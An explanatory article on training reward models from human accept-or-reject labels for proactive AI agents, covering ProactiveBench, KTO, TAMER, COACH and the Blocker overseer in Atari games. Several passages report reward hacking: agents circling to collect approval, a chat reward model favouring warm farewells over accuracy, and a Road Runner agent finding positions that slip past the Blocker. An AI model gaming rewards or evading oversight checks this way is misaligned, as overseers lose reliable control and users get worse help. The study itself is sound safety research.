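# Reward models trained on human accept or reject labels for agent-proposed actions

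## Accept or reject labels, reward models and agent training

An AI agent is a language model that takes or proposes actions through tools or software. One way to teach an agent which actions people want is to have it propose actions, ask people whether they would accept them, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their answers. The reward model can then predict whether people would accept new proposals, without anyone having to review them. Developers use these predictions to train the agent, choose among its proposals, or measure how good it is.

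*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProactiveBench, a collection of situations and the unrequested offers of help an agent makes in them. In the paper's example, a colleague called John emails the user to suggest a meeting. The agent, which can read the mailbox, offers to schedule the meeting, and the user accepts or dismisses the offer.

A *proposal* is an action or task that the agent offers to carry out. An *accept or reject label* is a yes-or-no human verdict on one proposal in its context, given by the user or by a paid annotator who reads a record of the situation. The context matters because an offer to add a meeting to the calendar is a nuisance if the meeting is already there. If several annotators judge the same proposal, a *majority vote* gives it the label that most of them chose. A *reward model* is trained to predict the human verdict. The *policy* is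 the agent seen as a rule that maps situations to actions, and agent training changes this rule.

### Why silence needs a label too

Most of the time the right move for an agent like this is to propose nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore count silence as a proposal of nothing and give it a verdict as well. Let $N = 1$ if the user needs help at that moment and $N = 0$ if not. The label $R$ is then

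$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent makes an offer and the user accepts it} \\ 1 & \text{if the agent stays silent and } N = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If labels covered only the offers an agent makes, and not the times it stays silent, training could teach it to make offers too rarely or too often. An agent trained to maximise the share of its offers that users accept would make one only when acceptance was nearly certain, and no label would record the help it failed to give. If the agent instead earned one point per acceptance and nothing otherwise, it would make offers constantly, because even an offer with a 5% chance of acceptance has a higher expected reward than staying silent.

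When silence is also labelled, the agent should offer help only if the user is more likely to accept it than to need nothing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user needs nothing. Silence then earns an "accept" 70% of the time, and an offer earns one at most 30% of the time, assuming that people accept only help they need. This rule treats a missed need and an unwanted interruption as equally bad, which is a design choice that isn't obviously right.

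When an agent proposes nothing, its choice is harder to label than a proposal because the user has nothing to accept or reject. Someone has to review the record afterward and decide whether the user needed help. In one ProactiveBench example, a user searches for remote working software and scrolls through the results while the agent proposes nothing, and the label for the agent's choice is "accepted".

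### Learning from yes-or-no labels

A common design for a reward model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in detail, is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score $s$. For yes-or-no labels the sigmoid function turns this score into a probability of acceptance, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 means 50%, and higher scores mean that acceptance is more likely. (Some reward models write out the word "accepted" or "rejected" instead.)

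Training needs a loss, a number that says how wrong a prediction was. For a label $y$ that is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the standard choice is the binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

In the example of John's email, if the reward model predicts an 80% chance of acceptance and the user accepts, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. If the user dismisses the offer, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$, about seven times as much. If the model had predicted a 99% chance of acceptance, a dismissal would have given a loss of 4.61. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is $p - y$, which is $-0.2$ for the acceptance and $0.8$ for the dismissal, so training raises the score after the acceptance and lowers it more strongly after the dismissal.

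If 70 out of 100 people would accept a proposal and the training data include all 100 labels, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so the model can in principle learn how divided people are. If a majority vote first reduces the 100 labels to a single "accept", the best prediction becomes $p = 1$, because the training data no longer include the 30 rejections.

The loss measures only how well the model predicts the verdict, which may depend little on whether the output was good. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user will react to a chat message with "love". The training data was a million conversations, 10% of which had that reaction. The messages the model scored highly were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

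### Comparing two outputs instead

Most reward models for chat systems learn from a different kind of verdict. A person sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one output depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

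Here $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid function as before. If two outputs score 2.0 and 0.6, the difference is 1.4, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is about 80%, and the loss is again about 0.22 if they do. Scores of 102.0 and 100.6 would give the same result because, as Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A model trained this way can rank proposals, but its scores have no natural zero, so a high score does not mean that anybody would accept the proposal. This is a serious problem for John's email, because the agent has to decide whether to make an offer at all. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly matches pairwise models to ranking and models that score each output on its own to cases that call for an independent score.

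Sometimes an agent only needs to rank its options. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that have already done some damage, for instance by posting a file of sensitive employee data in a public channel. Doing nothing is rarely attractive at that point, so the agent has to choose which repair plan to carry out. The researchers collected 1,130 pairwise comparisons of plans from 230 annotators and used them to train a reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Training took less than half an hour on one graphics processor.

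To test the reward model, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten plans for each of 50 tasks and carry out the plan that scored highest. People then compared the full results. The researchers estimate that people prefer the agent with the reward model to the same agent without it 67% of the time. The figure was 61% when GPT-4.1, a much larger model, chose the plan using a written list of criteria. The gain over no selection looks solid, but the advantage over the written criteria is less certain because an automated judge ranked those two systems in the opposite order.

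Annotators agreed little on the 130 pairs that two people rated. Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about what a good recovery is. Hasty rating could also explain the low kappa, though the annotators had to justify their choices in writing.

A statistical argument also favors comparisons. Verdicts often depend partly on the situation rather than the proposal. For example, a user in a bad mood rejects more of everything. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) model the reward as the sum of one part that depends on the action and another that depends only on the context. Subtracting the rewards of two actions in the same context cancels the second part, which removes a source of bias but can raise the variance of the estimate. They prove that, for linear models, neither pointwise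 nor pairwise learning is always better. Their theory covers numerical rewards with squared losses, so it is only a guide for yes-or-no labels. The context part also doesn't cancel when one of the two options is for the agent to stay silent, because a bad mood makes people less willing to accept offers and more willing to accept being left alone.

### Four routes from labels to the agent

Filtering is the simplest way to use a reward model. The agent generates many proposals for a set of recorded situations, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best ones. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model further to reproduce chosen example outputs, then makes the agent more likely to produce similar proposals. Lambert reports that successful versions generate 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. The selection rule matters because keeping the best proposal from every situation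 adds one to the training data even when all of them were bad, whereas a fixed minimum score leaves those situations out. If the agent should sometimes stay silent, the filtered set also needs examples in which silence was the right choice.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same generate-and-score procedure but does not change the agent's parameters, so it works even when the developer has no access to them. During use, the agent drafts several proposals and shows or carries out only the one that the reward model scores highest, as in the harm recovery experiment. The drawback is that the agent must generate N drafts for every decision.

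In reinforcement learning the reward model's score becomes the thing that training maximises. The current policy makes proposals, the reward model scores them, and an update makes proposals with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Then the new policy makes new proposals, and so on. Data produced by the same version of the agent that is being trained are *on-policy data*. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original agent, so that the quantity to maximise is

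$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{frozen copy}),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of output probabilities are and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there partly because reward models have blind spots, and a policy under this much pressure tends to find them. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Real users' verdicts can also stand in for the reward model, as with the coding tool Cursor Tab, which learns from live acceptances.

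Direct optimisation skips the reward model and trains the agent on the labels themselves. Methods that do this with yes-or-no labels go back at least to 2019, when one called unlikelihood training appeared. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a later one, also called KTO. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each labelled output the method computes $r$, the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to produce that output than a frozen copy is. It compares $r$ with a baseline $z_0$, an estimate of how far the agent has drifted overall. The loss is

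$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right] & \text{for an accepted output} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\right] & \text{for a rejected output,} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off and the two $\lambda$ weights say how much each kind of label counts. Accepted outputs should end up above the baseline and rejected ones below it. If the agent moves towards an accepted output in some crude way that changes everything else as well, $z_0$ rises along with $r$ and the loss hardly falls. The agent has to pick up what was specific to the accepted output.

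Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this type for pairs, on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO did as well or better. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, they discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO. This result is relevant to agents because their logs may hold many more rejections than acceptances. However, the experiments used chat replies rather than proposed actions, and most of the yes-or-no labels came from splitting up existing pairs. When they kept only one reply per prompt, to imitate naturally unpaired data, KTO still did better than DPO.

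KTO also has two drawbacks, both described in the paper that introduced it. It largely ignores examples that look very hard to learn, which helps when the label is wrong but hurts when the example is merely difficult. It also favours the majority when people disagree. In addition, a developer who uses KTO ends up without a reward model to score the finished agent.

### Measuring an agent on ten proposals

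The table follows an invented agent through ten moments. It makes six offers and stays silent four times.

| | What happens | Proposal | Verdict | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John's email suggests a meeting | Schedule it | Accept | True positive |
| 2 | A flight confirmation arrives | Add it to the calendar | Accept | True positive |
| 3 | A program crashes with an error | Explain the error | Accept | True positive |
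| 4 | The user pastes German text into an English report | Translate it | Accept | True positive |
| 5 | The user opens a code editor and does nothing | Open a terminal | Reject | False positive |
| 6 | The user compares hotel prices by hand | Book the first hotel | Reject | False positive |
| 7 | The user reads the news | None | Accept | True negative |
| 8 | The user scrolls through search results | None | Accept | True negative |
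| 9 | The user writes a diary entry | None | Accept | True negative |
| 10 | The user struggles to connect a payment service | None | Reject | False negative |

*Precision* is the share of the agent's offers that users accept, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. The *false alarm ratio* is the share that they reject, which is one minus precision, or 33%. *Recall* is the number of accepted offers divided by accepted offers plus missed needs. The agent missed one need, in row 10, so its recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

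$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

*Accuracy* is the share of all ten verdicts that are "accept", here 70%.

Recall is easy to inflate because only silence can count as a missed need. An agent that makes an offer at every moment has a recall of 100%, however bad its offers are. In row 6, for example, the user could have used some help with the hotels, but the agent's useless offer counts as a false positive and doesn't affect recall. Suppose the agent had also made offers in rows 7 to 10, and the user had accepted only the help with the payment service. Precision would fall to 50% and recall would rise to 100%, for an F1 score of 0.67. F1 would drop by only 0.06, even though the user would have dismissed five offers instead of two. F1 doesn't count correct silences, so the false alarm ratio and accuracy should be reported alongside it.

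The same formulas can evaluate a reward model. A "positive" is then any proposal, including silence, that the reward model would accept, and it is correct if the human label is also "accept". A high F1 score for a reward model means that its judgments match people's. An agent's F1 score instead depends on whether a judge approved of its offers and silences, and in ProactiveBench that judge is a reward model.

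## Early systems trained on human verdicts about single actions

Researchers trained models on human verdicts about single actions well before agents were language models. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent is a small program that learns to play a game. A person watches it and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove.

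From these key presses TAMER learns a model $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the trainer's verdict on action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

If the model predicts 0.2 for a Tetris placement and the trainer's verdict is 1, the error is 0.8, and the update raises the prediction by a fraction of that error. Disapproval lowers the prediction, and once another action has the highest prediction, the agent tries that action instead. Knox and Stone found that this led the agent to try enough different actions without choosing any at random. When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER makes no update, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied.

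Each verdict also has to be matched to the action it judges. This was easy in Tetris because the agent placed less than one piece per second. The other test was Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond, so TAMER spread each verdict over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Agents that show the user one proposed action at a time avoid this problem.

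Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game on average by the third game. The four methods that Knox and Stone list for comparison, which learned without a trainer, cleared five lines or fewer by then. Some later did far better, including a genetic algorithm that reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

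*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a deep neural network that could learn from screen images. Nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling by giving it 15 minutes of feedback, and six of the agents ended up playing better than their trainers.

### Why TAMER looks only at the immediate verdict

Most reinforcement learning agents maximise a sum of future rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. TAMER in effect uses $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who disapproves of a Tetris placement because it leaves a hole is judging how the hole will affect the rest of the game, so the agent doesn't need to calculate that effect itself.

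Summing the verdicts can also make an agent avoid finishing its task, because people praise more than they criticise. In a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Forty-five had given more positive than negative feedback in total, including some whose Tetris agents hardly cleared a line. Suppose an agent is meant to walk to a goal, where the episode ends, but can also walk in a circle that earns an average verdict of 0.5 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the circle is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, and with $\gamma = 1$ its value is infinite. Reaching the goal ends the positive verdicts, so the agent keeps circling, which Knox and Stone call the positive circuits problem.

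They tested it in Mountain Car with models of 19 trainers' verdicts. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, even though the agents collected more predicted approval than they did with $\gamma = 0$. The trainers had worked with agents that used $\gamma = 0$, which might have shaped how they gave feedback. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents in a small maze with $\gamma$ fixed from the start, and success again fell as $\gamma$ rose.

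The problem arises partly because the episode ends at the goal, which cuts off future praise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) turned simple tasks of this kind into continuing ones, and agents could then learn successfully from summed verdicts. For an agent that offers help, the equivalent of walking in circles would be making a long series of small, welcome offers without ever finishing the user's task.

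### Blocking actions before they happen

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used human verdicts only to stop agents from doing things that should never happen. The agents learned from the game's own score. In this method, called HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), a person sees a proposed action and decides whether it goes ahead, whereas a TAMER trainer reacts to an action the agent has already taken. HIRL is therefore the closer ancestor of accept or reject labels.

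At first, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, a safe action replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty. The system stores every proposed action with a label for whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker then learns to predict these labels using the cross-entropy loss. Once it predicts well on labels held back from its training, it takes over from the person and the game returns to normal speed.

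The Blocker outputs a probability, and the researchers set the threshold for blocking an action low enough to try to catch every catastrophe, even though this meant blocking some harmless actions. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, gave both kinds of error equal weight in their label for proactive agents.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues invented some. Two of the researchers did the labelling, which took about 4.5 hours per game.

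| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | No oversight | With the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. It even blocked every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously earned rewards for doing so.

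Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them caused fewer, but never stopped. Saunders and colleagues attributed the continued catastrophes in Pong to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops getting examples of why the zone is bad, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. After one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker avoids this problem because its parameters stay fixed while the agent's change.

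A fixed classifier can fail when the agent finds new behavior, as happened in Road Runner. In this game the player runs from a coyote, and dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets an agent replay part of the level and earn more points than it would on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker allowed this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Training had reinforced whatever got past the Blocker and scored well, so the agent found this strategy by trial and error, without any aim of fooling the Blocker.

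Labelling mistakes caused some of the failures. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

### What the labelling would cost on harder tasks

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations a person must watch for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. The cost was low because an untrained agent tries catastrophic actions all the time. After it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Starting with an agent that careful would have meant 110 days of labelling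 for the same simple rule.

For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate that a person would have to oversee the agent for at least a year, because an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. More efficient learners would explore the rooms sooner, but they would also learn to avoid catastrophes sooner, which makes examples rarer and can increase the oversight needed. The researchers suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early, and calling the person back only when the agent gets close to something dangerous or unfamiliar.

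Even so, the Blocker saved a lot of work where it succeeded. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues (2018) report labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, out of 5 million frames of training. At that rate, watching everything would take 500 hours. (They give 125 hours, which seems to be the number of four-hour sessions.)

*UniIntervene++* (2026) continues this line of work in robotics with a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to hand control back. Unlike the Blocker, which was fixed, this agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy. A human remains as a safety backstop.

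### Verdicts that go stale

In Road Runner, the agent moved into situations that the labels didn't cover. Even a label that does cover an action can go out of date if people judge that action against the agent's usual behavior. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they hadn't tested it.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog's route differed between groups of workers in the first two rounds, but in the third and last round every dog took the same detour around the forbidden cells. Workers who had previously seen the dog walk straight through those cells gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8. The average was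 −18.3 among workers who had already seen the detour and −10.8 among those who had seen the perfect route.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such verdicts with the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as usual, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of behaving as usual from the start. The experiment only partly supports the formula. It gives solid evidence that people reward improvement, but the unchanged dog had the lowest average rating. Under the formula, an unchanged dog would get about zero and a dog that had become worse would get the lowest rating. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

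John's email shows how this could affect an assistant. Suppose staying silent is worth 0, reminding the user to answer John is worth 4, and offering to schedule the meeting is worth 10. If the agent nearly always stays silent, the reminder has an advantage of $4 - 0 = 4$, and the user is pleased. Months later, the agent nearly always offers to schedule meetings. The same reminder now has an advantage of $4 - 10 = -6$, and the user dismisses it.

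A reward model trained only on the early labels would still predict that the user will accept the reminder. Adding an equal number of recent labels would bring its prediction to about 50%, which is wrong for both versions of the agent. One remedy is to keep collecting on-policy data and retraining, as Cursor Tab does.

MacGlashan and colleagues instead proposed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm with no reward model. It treats each verdict as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly. Approval makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged. TAMER can make an approved action less likely. In one demonstration, the researchers used many quick approvals to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot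 correctly stayed still and the trainer approved once, but the robot then drove forward. The model had predicted more than a single approval, so the update lowered its prediction for staying still until the prediction for driving forward was higher.

In a simulation with feedback computed from the advantage, COACH performed best, while 29% of TAMER runs never improved in 100 episodes. When the simulated feedback depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. In the robot tests, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. One of the researchers trained the robot, so other users might not do as well.

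The word "convergent" in COACH's name also needs qualifying. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage, and proves that a modified version converges for all three. Like KTO, COACH also produces no reward model for the developer to use.

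*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) keeps the reward model but converts a trainer's numerical ratings into pairwise comparisons. It compares only moments within a short time window, so that the trainer's standards have little time to change. Like other pairwise labels, these comparisons only teach a model to rank an agent's options.

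## How ProactiveBench collected accept or reject labels and took a majority vote

The ProactiveBench annotators read a written record of what someone was doing at a computer and judged the help that language models offered at that moment, whereas trainers in the early systems watched an agent act and judged what they saw. Lu and colleagues collected 1,760 entries, each containing a record of events, a proposal (or a decision not to make one), and separate verdicts from three annotators.

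### From keystrokes to five proposals

The records came from monitoring software that Lu and colleagues built on ActivityWatch, an open-source program that logs what people do on their computers. The software captured key presses, mouse clicks, visited web pages and the programming tools in use. In one raw sample, someone clicks in a web browser, types "swift ui" and the Chinese word for "list", and presses Enter. The researchers merged such fragments into longer segments, and a language model rewrote each segment as a plain sentence. In one example, the user switches to a code editor but does nothing there.

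Nine language models proposed tasks for each event. Lu and colleagues turned every proposal into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. The researchers kept the five proposals with the smallest total distance.

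This rule favours typical proposals over unusual ones. Suppose six models offer to schedule the meeting with John, and three offer to draft a reply suggesting another date. Suppose also that the distance is 0.1 between two offers of the same kind and 0.6 between two of different kinds. Each scheduling offer then has a total distance of $5 \times 0.1 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.3$ from the other eight, and each offer to draft a reply has $2 \times 0.1 + 6 \times 0.6 = 3.8$. All five places go to scheduling offers, so the annotators never see an offer to draft a reply, although a third of the models made one.

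Lu and colleagues give no reason for the rule. It probably removes some nonsensical proposals, but it also removes much of the diversity they used nine models to get. Five verdicts on near-identical proposals also provide less information than five verdicts on different ones. The larger risk is that a reward model trained on these labels will have to judge unusual proposals after seeing few examples like them. The Blocker failed in Road Runner when the agent found a position that was probably unlike the Blocker's training examples.

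### Three options and two variables

At time $t$ the agent's proposal is

$$P_t = f_\theta(E_t, A_t, S_t),$$

where $E_t$ stands for events such as an arriving email, $A_t$ for the user's activities, $S_t$ for the state of the computer, such as the content of open web pages, and $\theta$ for the agent's parameters. The user's verdict $R_t$ depends on the proposal, the activities and the state. It is the label $R$ defined earlier, now with a time index: 1 for an accepted offer, or for silence ($P_t = \varnothing$) when the user needs no help ($N_t = 0$), and 0 otherwise. The agent should maximise its expected value. The need variable enters the label only when the agent is silent, so a mistake about $N_t$ corrupts the labels for silence and leaves those for offers alone.

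Annotators saw the events and five proposals with checkboxes, and ticked the proposals they would want. They could accept, reject or "reject all", which Lu and colleagues define as the judgment that the events imply no task the user might assign. Choosing "reject all" sets $N_t$ to 0, and accepting a proposal sets it to 1.

The written instructions are broader than this definition. They tell annotators to choose "reject all" if none of the tasks is appropriate or if they would not want to be disturbed. *Data Overview*, the project's guide to its data, also says to choose it when no task is suitable. A user who badly needs help but gets five useless offers can therefore be recorded as needing nothing, and silence would then count as correct. The distance rule makes this more likely, because when one of five similar offers is useless, the others tend to be useless too. Some scenes avoided this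 problem by giving annotators two choices, not allowing "reject all", and asking directly whether the user needed help.

Voting on each proposal separately can also reject every proposal when all the annotators wanted help. If the first of three annotators ticks only proposal 1 out of five, the second only proposal 2, and the third only proposal 3, no proposal gets more than one vote, so the majority rejects all five. Lu and colleagues set $N_t = 1$ if "one prediction is labeled as accepted", but don't say whether one annotator's tick is enough.

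### A silence that all three annotators rejected

In one published entry, the agent proposes nothing, and all three annotators reject that choice. The user is writing notes on sustainable brands in a code editor. Over about nine and a half minutes, they also visit the website of Katla, a clothing brand, look at its loungewear, and type notes about its prices. The entry marks the user as needing help. In the notation above, $P_t = \varnothing$ and $N_t = 1$, so $R_t = 0$.

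The label doesn't record what the agent should have offered, which might have been to collect the prices in a table. An agent trained on this entry alone could learn to speak up in such a situation but not what to propose. It can also be hard to tell whether a user needs help. The user who searched for remote working software was browsing in much the same way, and silence counted as correct there. The visible difference is that the Katla user was copying information by hand.

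### What a single "reject" covers

Rejected offers are just as varied. Lu and colleagues describe four types of failure, all with examples from GPT-4o or its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

| Type | What the user does | What the agent offers | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a task | Switches to a code editor | Coding tips, if the user wants to ask | It invites a chat and proposes no action |
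| Unspecific | Searches for a fade effect in JavaScript | A list of resources on advanced topics | It is too vague and too much to carry out |
| Irrelevant | Creates a file called list.swift | Tips on managing files | It has nothing to do with the user's aim |
| Unwanted | Opens their own web page in a browser | Help if the fade effect doesn't work | Nobody knows yet whether it works |

In the first three cases the agent should have offered something else, and in the last it should have waited. $R_t$ is 0 in every case, so the label doesn't show which change to make. A reward model can still learn some of these differences because it is trained on the proposal and the events along with the label. Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write an explanation for each judgment. The annotators only ticked boxes, so these explanations are GPT-4o's account of why people voted as they did.

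### What a vote of three achieves

Suppose for now that every proposal has a correct label and that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways with probability $p^2(1-p)$ each:

$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.8$ this gives $0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$, so the vote cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. For $p = 0.9$ it gives 0.972. When $p$ is below 0.5, the vote is less accurate than a single annotator. For example, if each annotator is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

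Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, derived the general formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among any odd number of annotators. They note that when each annotator's accuracy is $p = 0.9$, going from three annotators to eleven brings little benefit. They also show that if three annotators have accuracies of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the majority is right 91% of the time, which is less often than the best annotator alone.

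Collecting three votes per proposal also costs three times as much as collecting one. The 5,280 verdicts in ProactiveBench could have covered 5,280 different proposals once each. Sheng and colleagues found that whether repeating labels is the better use of money depends on how noisy the labels are, how many examples there are already, and how much a new example costs. Each new ProactiveBench example requires recorded activity and proposals from nine models, which favours repeating labels.

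### Errors that the annotators share

The formula holds only if annotators make mistakes independently, but all three read the same record. Suppose the record misleads everybody 10% of the time, and each annotator is otherwise right with probability 0.9. A single annotator is then right 81% of the time, and the majority is right $0.9 \times 0.972$, or about 87%, of the time. If the errors were fully independent, three annotators with the same 81% accuracy would reach about 91%. Adding annotators could not raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because they would all read the misleading record too.

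For example, a user who stays in a code editor without doing anything could be stuck, thinking or making coffee. Unlike the user, the annotators have to guess which. Because they were computer science students, they may well make the same guess about what a programmer needs.

Annotators were told to consider their own "potential needs" in the situation, but they read the five offers on a labelling page as part of their job, whereas a user gets an offer in the middle of other work. They might therefore accept offers that would irritate them in practice. The advantage of using outsiders is that they can judge the agent's silences after the fact, and several of them can judge the same moment.

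In the demo that Lu and colleagues released, the actual user judges each offer, which appears as a pop-up that they can accept, dismiss or ignore. If they ignore it, the agent makes fewer offers, on the assumption that the user is busy. The annotators had no option equivalent to ignoring an offer, and comparing their labels with users' own responses would show how much this matters. Lu and colleagues leave evaluation with users to future work.

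The ProactiveBench paper reports that annotators reached an agreement ratio of 91.67% on the 120 test entries, but it doesn't define the ratio. It equals 110 out of 120, so it could mean that the vote was unanimous on 110 entries and split on 10. If it is instead the share of pairs of annotators who agreed, 15 votes were split. If it is the share of individual verdicts that matched the majority, 30 votes were split, a quarter of the test set.

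Agreement is high on any of these readings. The published test results imply that accepts and rejects were equally common, so two annotators who guessed at random would agree half the time. On the pairwise reading, Cohen's kappa would be $(0.9167 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) \approx 0.83$, compared with 0.15 for the harm recovery plans. This is good evidence that the annotators applied similar standards to the test entries. It can't rule out shared errors, since three people who misread a record in the same way would still agree. The agreement figure also doesn't cover the 1,640 training entries.

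### When people want different things

Voting formulas of this kind belong to a family of results called jury theorems. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that the main assumption of these results is that one of the two alternatives is objectively correct. That holds for whether a meeting is already in the calendar, but it may not hold for whether an offer to schedule the meeting is welcome.

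Suppose 60% of users would accept an offer and 40% would find it annoying. A majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators would produce the label "accept" with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$, so the label depends partly on which annotators were chosen. With 101 annotators, the label would be "accept" about 98% of the time, but it still wouldn't show that 40% of users would find the offer annoying.

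The majority label also doesn't record how close the vote was, and it sets the target to 1 after either a 3–0 or a 2–1 vote. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and both labels are equally likely beforehand. After a 3–0 vote, the odds that the majority is right are $(0.8/0.2)^3 = 64$ to 1, or 98%. After a 2–1 vote, two opposing votes cancel out and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, the same as for a single annotator. Nearly half of votes (48%) would split 2–1.

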